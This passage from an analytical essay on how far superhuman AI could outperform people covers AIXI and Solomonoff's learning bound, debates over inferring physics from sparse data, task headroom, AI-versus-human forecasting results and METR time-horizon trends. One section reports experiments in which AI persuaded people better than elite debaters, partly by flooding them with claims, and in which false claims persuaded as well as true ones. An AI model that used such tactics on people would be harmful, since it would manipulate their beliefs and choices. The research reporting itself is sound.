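If the proof holds, the limit applies to superhuman minds too, but it is very weak at ordinary sizes. With c equal to 1 and n equal to 1,000, the formula gives a minimum of about 500,000 operations, fewer than the million entries in the grid. The best known methods need around 2ⁿ, and the proof doesn't rule out methods almost anywhere between the two. The failed hypothesis set a much stronger limit but had no proof. A forecaster who uses an upper bound from computer science should check whether anyone has proved it and what it requires at the relevant size.

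### The best possible learner

How much could an ideal mind learn from a given amount of evidence? The Legg–Hutter score, the measure of intelligence described earlier, leads to an answer. For an agent π it is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ, each with its own rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect there, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so one that needs 20 bits counts about a thousandth as much as one that needs 10.

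Hutter defined AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score. It starts with every program that could be producing its environment and gives each program of length l a weight of 2^(−l). When it makes an observation, it drops the programs that predicted something else. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward over time across the remaining programs. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because finding out which program is right leads to more reward later.

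Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to solve the halting problem to know what every program would output. Genewein and colleagues explain that programs can approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but the simple versions need rapidly growing amounts for each small gain. AIXI is also the best only on average. A specialist may beat it in a particular environment, and the average depends on the programming language used to measure the length of a program. In its original form, AIXI can model only computable things and is not computable itself, so it can't represent itself as part of the world.

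Its way of predicting, which Ray Solomonoff invented in the 1960s, comes with a guarantee. Suppose that the observations are a string of bits from a program K bits long, and that the predictor always bets on the next bit with more weight behind it. Each time it is wrong, it drops at least half of the remaining weight. The weights add up to no more than 1 at the start, so after m mistakes at most 2^(−m) is left. The true program is never wrong and keeps its weight of 2^(−K), which means that m can't exceed K. If the observations are partly random, Solomonoff's bound applies to the gap between the predictor's probability for the next bit, M, and the true probability, μ:

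Σ E[(M − μ)²] ≤ (ln 2/2) K(μ).

The left side is the expected total of the squared errors over all time. If a one-kilobyte program (about 8,000 bits) generates the world's observations, this total never exceeds about 2,800, even over billions of predictions.

No learner can guarantee far fewer mistakes than the number of bits it has to learn. For any predictor, there is a string of K bits that it gets wrong at every bit, and a program only slightly longer than K bits can print that string. So even an ideal mind has to learn the facts of its world from observation, and it may make up to about one mistake for each bit of information in those facts.

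### Relativity from a falling apple

Solomonoff's bound helps settle a dispute about how much a superintelligence could infer from very little data. Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) is meant to show how much a mind can learn if it thinks hard enough about each observation. In it, people receive a message of 4,194,304 bits from outside their universe and spend years extracting everything they can from it. Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligence with a webcam would have general relativity as a hypothesis "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple", though he allowed that it might still rate Newton's theory higher.

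Measuring acceleration takes at least three frames. If the apple is at heights y₁, y₂ and y₃ in frames a time t apart, its acceleration is (y₁ − 2y₂ + y₃)/t². At 30 frames a second, the size of y₁ − 2y₂ + y₃ is about 1.1 centimetres, which is large enough for a webcam to record. Checking that the acceleration stays the same would take a fourth frame.

titotal, the pen name of a computational physicist, replied that the frames show only that the apple accelerates, and not why. According to Newton, objects attract one another, but a video of two apples falling side by side shows them moving down at the same rate and not towards each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds this would move each apple about a nanometre (titotal's figure is ten times smaller, apparently because of a slip in dividing by the mass).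 A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. To explain the fall by Newton's theory, the superintelligence would have to assume a huge unseen mass below the picture. It would be simpler to assume that things just accelerate downwards, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

Relativity would be even harder to infer from this video, because it predicts the same pictures as Newton's theory. Their predictions for a one-metre fall differ by less than a nanometre, and a slightly different value for the strength of gravity would remove even that difference. Physicists first distinguished the theories by a drift in Mercury's orbit of about 43 arcseconds a century, and then by the bending of starlight near the Sun.

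The size of an image file is a poor measure of how much the image reveals about physics. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders argue that a few images seem to hold more than enough information to identify general relativity, because they contain megabytes and a program for the theory might fit into a kilobyte. But most of those megabytes describe the colour of the apple's skin and the noise in the camera. As titotal points out, a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on contains almost no useful information.

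The bit-counting goes wrong under Solomonoff's method because observations that two programs predict equally well don't change the ratio of their weights. If the shortest program that uses relativity is 500 bits longer than the shortest one with constant acceleration, it starts with about 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ of the other's weight and still has that fraction after the third frame. The bound guarantees good predictions of the next frame, which a predictor can make without learning what gravity is.

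In one sense Yudkowsky's claim is still true. An ideal predictor has relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame, but it already had relativity and every other computable theory before the first. A superhuman mathematician might also invent relativity with no camera at all, as Riemann invented the geometry decades before Einstein used it. The apple does not provide the evidence in either case. titotal also revealed that the apple and the grass pictured in the essay were computer graphics. The programs that drew them contained neither Newton's law of gravitation nor Einstein's, so a mind that confidently deduced relativity from those pictures would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

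Yudkowsky's broader point, that people use evidence inefficiently, still holds. Urbain Le Verrier reported the drift in Mercury's orbit in 1859, and Einstein explained it in 1915. The 56-year delay came mostly from a lack of ideas. A better mind could have shortened it a great deal, and titotal agrees that an AI could have found the laws of physics much faster from the same experiments. But it could not have found them before anyone had observed Mercury through a good telescope. To estimate how much a more intelligent mind would speed up a discovery, a forecaster can therefore ask whether the decisive observations already exist or whether someone still has to run experiments and wait for the results.

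### Is curing ageing possible?

Genewein and colleagues list most of these limits, along with limits on measuring and rearranging matter. They admit that it is hard to tell from the list whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain, or restore the pre-industrial climate and wildlife.

These feats fall well within all of the limits. A human body repairs itself on about 100 watts, so no energy limit prevents better repair. Finding the ideal treatment might be a hard problem in the worst case, but so is finding the shortest route through a set of towns, and researchers have done that for Sweden. A patient also doesn't need the ideal treatment. Chaos makes it impossible to predict the motion of every molecule in a cell, but doctors can treat infections without doing so. Still, none of this proves that a cure exists. Biology might contain an obstacle that doesn't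 follow from any general law, such as several kinds of damage that each make the others harder to repair.

Nature sometimes provides better evidence of what is possible than these laws do, because anything that exists must be possible. Bowhead whales can live for about two hundred years, so physics allows a large mammal to last that long. This doesn't show that anyone could make a human body last as long, particularly one that is already eighty years old.

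## On which tasks would greater intelligence change the result?

How much a smarter mind could improve on human results depends on the task's headroom, which is the gap between the best human result and the best result possible with the same information and resources. No mind can do better than the best people on a task with no headroom, but a smarter one might outperform them as much as Stockfish does in chess if there is a lot. Even if a cure for ageing is possible, a smarter mind could find it sooner than people would only if the search has headroom. Nobody can measure headroom exactly without knowing the best possible result, but a forecaster can often see what stops people from doing better.

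| What stops improvement | Example | What a better mind would add |
|---|---|---|
| A ceiling on the score | Spelling every word of a letter correctly | Nothing, once someone spells them all |
| Noise | Calling a coin toss | Nothing, unless it can measure the toss |
| Missing data | Choosing between theories in particle physics | Little, until someone builds a bigger accelerator |
| Slow experiments | Testing whether a drug keeps patients alive for five years | Fewer wasted trials, though each still takes five years |
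| Other people's consent | Getting permission for a new airport | A more acceptable plan, or a better case for it |
| Search | Proving a theorem, or finding a flaw in a program | A lot, as long as there are better results left to find |

Most projects have several of these bottlenecks. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within about two days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020. Manufacturing, testing and approval then took until December. A mind that designed the vaccine in two seconds would have saved about two days out of eleven months. But the design was quick only because researchers had spent years learning how to deliver mRNA into cells and how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the right shape. Much of that work was search, and a better mind might have finished it long before the pandemic.

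### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposes asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and over what period. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force with too few planes, for example, gains nothing from another pilot. Amodei imagines millions of copies of a mind smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He rejects both the idea that they would transform the world within days and the idea that they would add very little.

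Amodei's list of limiting factors, which overlaps with the table, includes the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the unpredictability of chaotic systems, what people will permit, and physical laws. All but physical laws may loosen with time. For example, researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now have to learn from live animals, or design trials that need less time and paperwork. Amodei therefore expects these factors to hold intelligence back at first, but less and less as it is used to work around them. He also thinks AI will probably help build better AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because the other factors will still limit the pace of progress.

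A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* didn't see how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks can't be avoided. Amodei doesn't claim they can't, so the disagreement is mainly about how soon better minds would find ways around them, which the framework alone can't settle.

Amodei offers some signs that a field has high returns to intelligence, and he applies them to biology. He estimates that perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new tool, accounts for more than half of the field's progress. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often with a much larger number of talented researchers. His evidence is that the same few people often make several of them, that many began as cheap side projects, and that some came years later than they could have. For example, biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system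 of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

This evidence is suggestive, but it has other explanations. Scientists who make one big discovery get more money and better students, which helps them make a second. Part of the CRISPR delay came from missing data. Researchers described the repeated sequences in 1987 but worked out their purpose only around 2005, when they found that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses. They could not have found those matches before someone had sequenced the viruses. Making the editing tool took seven more years, and a better mind might have shortened that period the most.

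### The claim that people are already near the limit

Some writers think that greater intelligence would improve results only a little on the tasks people worry about most. In *AI Will Change the World, but Won't Take It Over by Playing "3-Dimensional Chess"* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman expected AI to surpass people at short-term tasks with clear feedback, but saw long-term strategy, such as running a company or a country, as different. They argued that the world is so chaotic that extra processing power soon stops improving long-term plans, so a human leader with good short-term AI tools could compete with an AI that did its own long-term planning.

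Data on chief executives give some support for this. Renée Adams and colleagues (2018) matched Swedish business records with the tests that men took at 18 for military service. The chief executives of large companies had scored about as well on cognitive ability as doctors, which is well above average, but thousands of Swedes had scored higher. If more intelligence always made for much better strategy, one might expect companies to compete for the cleverest people. But boards may be bad at choosing, and the study covers only the narrow range of human ability.

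In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that few real tasks reward fast calculation the way chess does. In many other tasks, they expect randomness in the world to cause a high "irreducible error", and they think people are already close to that limit. They make this view more testable by predicting that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

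Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these predictions aren't quite precise. It is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as a forecaster's slight overconfidence or a persuader's limited patience.

### Irreducible for whom?

Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (The tournament scores in Sotala's example counted both outcomes, which doubles the number.) If an event has probability p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

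p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

If an event has probability p and a forecaster says q, her expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where lower is better. The second term is her own error, which disappears if she says exactly p. The first term remains however good she is. When p is 0.7, the best possible expected score is 0.21. If she said 0.8, she would expect 0.22, so correcting a ten-point mistake would improve her score by only 0.01. On this view, a superhuman forecaster has little room to improve the score.

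But p depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose that governments in a certain position survive 70% of votes of no confidence, so the best expected score is 0.21. A forecaster who reads the local newspapers learns which of these governments have been promised a small party's support. Half have, and they survive 90% of the time, while the rest survive 50% of the time. Her best expected scores for the two groups are 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.17, so error that had looked irreducible has fallen by about a fifth. A forecaster who knew how every member would vote could get close to zero.

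Whether this counts as headroom depends on where the information comes from. If the newspapers are public and nobody else read them or saw what they implied, a more diligent or intelligent mind could do better with the same resources. If the party leader has told nobody their decision, that mind would have to find a way to learn it. And if the leader hasn't decided yet, there may be no fact to discover. So to show that people are near the limit, Narayanan and Kapoor would need evidence that skilled forecasters already extract nearly everything from the available information.

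The best-known evidence of this kind comes from a 2010 study by Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and colleagues. It found that prediction markets, where people bet on events, beat simple statistical models by only 3% on American football games and 6% on film takings. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander answers that football is a strange place to look for predictability. The league caps spending on players and shares out new talent to keep teams evenly matched, because nobody would watch a game with a known result.

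On a set of mostly geopolitical questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, professional forecasters beat constant guesses of 50% by 0.13 Brier points, compared with 0.04 in the sports data. Typical scores are therefore about 0.12 on Metaculus and 0.21 in sports. A forecaster who knew all the odds perfectly would score 0.12 if every favourite had an 86% chance of winning, and 0.21 if every favourite had a 70% chance. So world events are more predictable than football, but these scores don't show how much more predictable they could become.

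### AI forecasters against people

The most direct test is to have AI systems forecast events that haven't happened yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench does this, comparing language models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, as of October 2025 superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). If the superforecasters' odds were exactly right, that gap would mean the model's odds were off by about 14 percentage points on a typical question.

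ForecastBench's overall score gives equal weight to questions about data series, such as temperatures and share prices, and questions taken from public forecasting sites. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, some questions in the second group concern new geopolitical situations or emerging risks, while others ask for figures such as the price of a commodity on a given date. The benchmark's organisers have reported that a top-ranked AI system was ahead on the second group. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that this group includes questions such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, which call for sports statistics more than political judgement. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but readers can check this objection themselves.

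ForecastBench's comparison of AI models with superforecasters has biases in both directions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports complaints that the human baseline dates from 2024, while AI developers can keep submitting new systems. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* pointed out a bias in favor of the humans, which is that the benchmark compares a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. Crowds usually beat their typical members, so a single superforecaster would have been easier to beat.

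People and machines compete on more equal terms in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament of about fifty questions. In spring 2026 people took the first two places and a system from the start-up Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Such systems add a program that guides a standard model through lengthy research. A simpler bot, a Claude model with access to news searches, came 33rd among more than 1,100 human entrants. But *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that it was also only 33rd among the 54 who answered most of the questions.

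Luck matters a great deal over fifty questions. If the gap between two forecasters' Brier scores typically varies by 0.1 from one question to the next, their average gap over the tournament is uncertain by 0.1/√50, or about 0.014, not much less than the gap between superforecasters and GPT-4.5. Partway through the summer Cup, only two of the human top ten from spring were in the top ten again, along with two bots, and one of Preseen's systems had dropped to about 40th. Alexander concluded that the best people and the best bots were too close to separate, with bots perhaps slightly ahead in finance and people elsewhere.

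*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to Narayanan and Kapoor, says that their predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will. Results up to summer 2026 suggest that this was premature for forecasting. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja turned the forecasting claim into a question that would resolve yes if AI outperformed superforecasters who had no AI assistance by the end of November 2026. A yes would not fully refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because their claim allowed people to work in teams and use simple automated tools. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* adds that no AI had yet competed directly against its own teams of superforecasters.

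Founders of AI forecasting companies make far bolder claims. One told Alexander his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another said his was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them, but nobody has published an independent check, and founders whose systems lost money would have had less reason to talk to him.

Even if the Kalshi story is true, it is weak evidence of how accurate the system was. To multiply $35 by 57,000 in seven months, a trader has to gain about 5.4% a day, which she could do by noticing mispriced bets before anyone else. Small advantages in accuracy also compound quickly. A bettor who wins 54% of the time at even odds and stakes 8% of her money each time would typically have about 25 times her starting money after a thousand bets, if her own bets didn't move the odds. So a forecaster could be barely more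 accurate than people and still win most of their money.

### How much room is left?

Alexander tried to estimate the limit of forecasting with what he calls napkin maths. He used a scale on which GPT-4 scores 0, professional forecasters score about 35, and perfect foresight scores 100. Then he tried three comparisons:

- If the best possible AI improved on people by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models, it would reach 56.
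- If it improved on Samotsvety, an exceptionally successful forecasting team, by as much as Samotsvety improved on ordinary professionals, it would reach 65.
- If top forecasters were as far from the limit as he thinks top chess players are, it would reach 85.

Alexander illustrates these scores with an event that a prediction market puts at 50% and that does happen. On average, the three hypothetical forecasters would have given it 54%, 56% and 62%. These improvements would be useful to anyone making many decisions, but they fall far short of certainty. Each comparison assumes that progress in forecasting resembles some other kind of progress, and that assumption is in dispute. Alexander still thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will end up far above the best people.

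In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, published in AGI Friday, Daniel Reeves says he thinks Alexander trusts the recent progress of AI forecasters too much and would concede too much to Narayanan and Kapoor if forecasting turned out to have a hard ceiling. Reeves seems right on the second point. Even if nobody could foresee elections, a better mind might still prove better theorems or design better drugs, because noise doesn't limit those tasks in the same way.

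### AI persuaders against debaters and canvassers

The evidence on persuasion favours machines more clearly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a person or an AI, without being told which it was. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

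The researchers gave the human side several advantages. They found their best ordinary persuaders through a tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of these debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

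| Persuaders | Change in agreement compared with the control group, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The lead over coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone, while the other leads come from all three experiments combined, so the rows don't add up to the same total. Coaching may not have helped, since the debaters' improvement was small enough to be due to chance. No person in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

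The AI's advantage came largely from its speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and writing speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups, that number correlated closely with persuasiveness.

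This result only partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Per word, the AI was no better than a well-prepared debater, so the experiment gives no evidence of a superhuman ability to find the right thing to say. But Narayanan and Kapoor expected speed to be irrelevant in most areas, and in text conversations the AI's speed was enough to beat world champions.

Extra speed will eventually stop helping, because people can only read so fast. The AI's messages came to about 1,900 words per conversation, which takes nearly eight minutes to read at 250 words a minute, and the conversations lasted about fourteen minutes. Three times as many words would take 23 minutes to read. Once the reader's attention is the limit, an AI would have to make each sentence more convincing to persuade people more, and the experiments don't show how far it could do that.

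### Donations, scams and self-interest

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured what people did as well as what they said. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, increased donations by 6.6 pence compared with the control group. The AI increased them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

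Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to this sort of test. Discussing an earlier study in which people could give up a £20 bonus, they pointed out that people often donate to charity anyway, so such a test provides little evidence about whether an AI could talk someone into something dangerous. Their objection applies even more strongly to £1. The experiment shows that AI can be better than professionals at persuading people to give away a small sum, but it doesn't test the prediction about self-interest.

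It may be hard to test that prediction cleanly. The victims of an investment fraud act against their own interests, but they believe they are about to get rich. The fraudster needs to make them believe something false, and the experiments offer some evidence about that. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. However, people are likely to be more careful with their savings than with their opinion of a policy, and a fraudster's victim can ask a friend for advice.

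The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. An AI that talked to the same person every week might do much better, but nobody tested this. All the conversations were written exchanges between strangers, and a trusted friend or a good salesman in the same room might be harder to beat.

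Narayanan and Kapoor are expanding the essay into a book, according to their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They don't seem to have replied publicly to the 2026 results on forecasting or persuasion.

### Judging a ceiling from a narrow lead

A narrow lead over the best people doesn't show how much room for improvement remains. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by only 3½ to 2½, and chess programs then kept improving until they could give grandmasters a knight's head start. In draughts, by contrast, 33 of the 39 games between world champion Marion Tinsley and the program Chinook in 1992 ended in draws, and researchers later proved that perfect play leads to a draw. Frequent draws between the strongest players suggest that they are running out of room to improve.

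Agreement between forecasters is roughly equivalent to a draw in a game. If two forecasters give probabilities q₁ and q₂, the average of their forecasts has a better expected Brier score than the average of their two scores, by exactly (q₁ − q₂)²/4. If two equally good forecasters typically disagree by 20 percentage points, averaging their forecasts would gain 0.01, so each of them could improve by at least that much. If the best forecasters came to agree on nearly everything, this argument would no longer show any room for improvement.

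Agreement among forecasters would not prove that they had reached the limit of accuracy, because they might all be making the same mistake. Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, and they said 7% and 8.8%. A human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. These estimates may be close to the best possible answer, or the forecasters may share an assumption about medicine that a much better mind would recognize as wrong.

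The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues, in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement that will overturn arguments about what it can't do. Self-improvement could overcome a limit that comes from human habits of thought, but it could not improve a forecast that already uses everything anyone could know. We don't yet know which of these limits holds forecasters back, and a tie between people and bots in 2026 can't settle the question.

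Small gains on single tasks can also become large ones when a project has many steps. If mistakes are independent, someone who gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 21% of thirty-step plans without a mistake. At 99% a step, the figure is 74%. A mind slightly better than people at every step could therefore succeed much more often at long projects. It would gain less in fields such as aviation, where people already check one another's work and catch most mistakes before they do harm.

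## How far can measured trends be carried past human level?

Estimating headroom one task at a time is slow, so many forecasters measure how fast machines have been improving and extend the trend. This works beyond human level only if the scale they use still measures ability there. Most scales that AI researchers use stop working at about the level of the people who made them.

### Tests that run out

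A typical benchmark is a set of questions with known answers, so no system can score above 100%. Two systems that answer everything correctly get the same score, even if one is far more capable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading benchmarks often "saturate" within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score close to the maximum. Researchers then write a harder test, but its scores aren't comparable with those from the old one. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (Second Thoughts) points out that nobody can forecast benchmark scores for 2035, because tests hard enough to challenge that year's systems don't exist yet.

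Some scales have a ceiling in their formula. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, proposes ten measures of progress towards superintelligence. For each one he turns a raw result r into a score of

clip((r − L)/(U − L), 0, 1),

where L is a strong baseline and U is a target such as the performance of an expert team. "Clip" means that anything above 1 counts as 1. If U is the expert team's result, a system that did ten times better than the team would get the same score as one that only equalled it.

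Human graders create another ceiling. Suppose experts answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the test's makers use the experts' answers as the answer key. A system that was right every time would score 80%, while a system that gave the same answers as the experts, mistakes included, would score 100%. Graders can often recognise work better than their own, but a brilliant research plan that they couldn't follow would look much like a bad one.

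### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, avoids the 100% cap by measuring tasks in human working time. It introduced this "time horizon" in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and publishes new values in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The procedure has three main steps:

1. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task, most of which involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. It averages the times of those who succeed.
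2. It runs an AI model on each task six times.
3. It fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t. The curve has the form p = 1/(1 + (t/H)^β), where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works, since models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. It is also an average over very different tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

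*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 35 months, or one doubling every 4.7 months.

Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, objects to measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. Different tasks are hard for people and machines. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes a person several minutes and a computer almost no time, whereas language models long struggled to count the r's in "strawberry". Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people on unrealistic tasks. A computer scores the tasks, mistakes seldom have lasting consequences, and no one has to deal with other people.

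These are good reasons not to read a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do 12 hours of anyone's job, and METR gives the same warning. They are weaker objections to the growth rate. If METR's testers were all twice as slow as typical experts, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, while a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate could still be distorted if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

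### Two hundred working years

If a 12-hour time horizon doubled every four months for five years, it would double fifteen times and reach about 390,000 hours. At 2,000 hours a year, that is nearly 200 years of full-time work. The result depends heavily on the assumed starting horizon and doubling time. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and the doubling time from 2019 to early 2025 was about seven months.

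| Horizon in February 2026 | After five years, doubling every 4 months | After five years, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 82 working years | 1 working year |
| 12 hours | 197 working years | 2.3 working years |
| 66 hours | 1,081 working years | 13 working years |

The extrapolation started at 12 hours, which was already near the limit of what METR could measure. To put an upper bound on a model's ability, METR needs some tasks that the model fails. In January 2026 METR (2026) acknowledged that its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that were too hard for the latest models, and in May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set. The extrapolation therefore leaves the reliable range in less than one doubling.

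A 200-year horizon is also hard to interpret, because nobody has worked on one task for 200 years. It can't be read as the work of 200 people for a year, because METR counts only coherent tasks that people can't trivially split up. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault and makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. A 200-year horizon also would not be a thousandth of the 200,000 person-years that Genewein and colleagues use to define superintelligence, because the experts in their definition divide the work among themselves.

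It is better to read the number as a claim about shorter tasks. If we assume for simplicity that β is 1, the chance of failing a task of length t is t/(t + H). With H at 197 years, the machine would fail about one in 200 of the projects that take a person one year. If β were smaller, it would fail more often. This claim is at least about work that people do, but to check it METR would need hundreds of year-long projects and people willing to complete them. METR already declines to report 99% horizons, partly because measuring them would take so many more tasks.

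Even within the measured range, the same proportional increase in the time a task takes people doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows how difficulty rises between one year and ten years of human time.

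*General capability* (Gregory Lewis, 2026) argues that AI capability has no fixed unit like the degree Celsius, which is the same amount of heating anywhere on a thermometer. Scores can therefore show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. Time horizons can grow exponentially in hours while growth in the capability that matters to the forecaster speeds up or slows down.

### Whether the slope stays the same

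Extending the line also assumes that progress continues at the same rate, but the horizon trend has already changed slope once. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimates growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been devoting a rapidly rising share of their computing power to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Once that share is large, the computing power used for reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the total.

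Using AI to do AI research may instead steepen the trend. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, it concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the increase to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the public report, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. They can't easily rule out the alternative explanation, from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, that greater spending and other inputs account for much of the acceleration. The past trend doesn't show whether AI will speed up AI research enough to steepen the line before shortages of money and electricity flatten it.

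Forecasts of this kind can fail quickly. One team measured how well models perform without writing out their reasoning. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, they predicted that the time horizon for work done this way could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated that it would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They then tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, so it had about reached the end-of-decade figure within months. The range is wide because the model answered almost everything on their tests correctly.

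Models appear to handle much shorter tasks in everyday work than on benchmarks. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark trends with figures that companies have published about their own researchers' use of AI. Models succeeded 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after he adjusted for badly specified requests, sixteen minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark estimates were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because task length is measured by how long a person takes. METR's testers are new to each problem, and someone who already knows the project may be up to ten times faster.

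Naam also argues that the real horizon is growing much more slowly than forecasters predicted, but that depends on the success rate used to measure it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in March its agents completed 23% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and that by October they completed 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours. The length of task they could do at the March success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months, even if the length they could do reliably had grown less. Success also varied with the type of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

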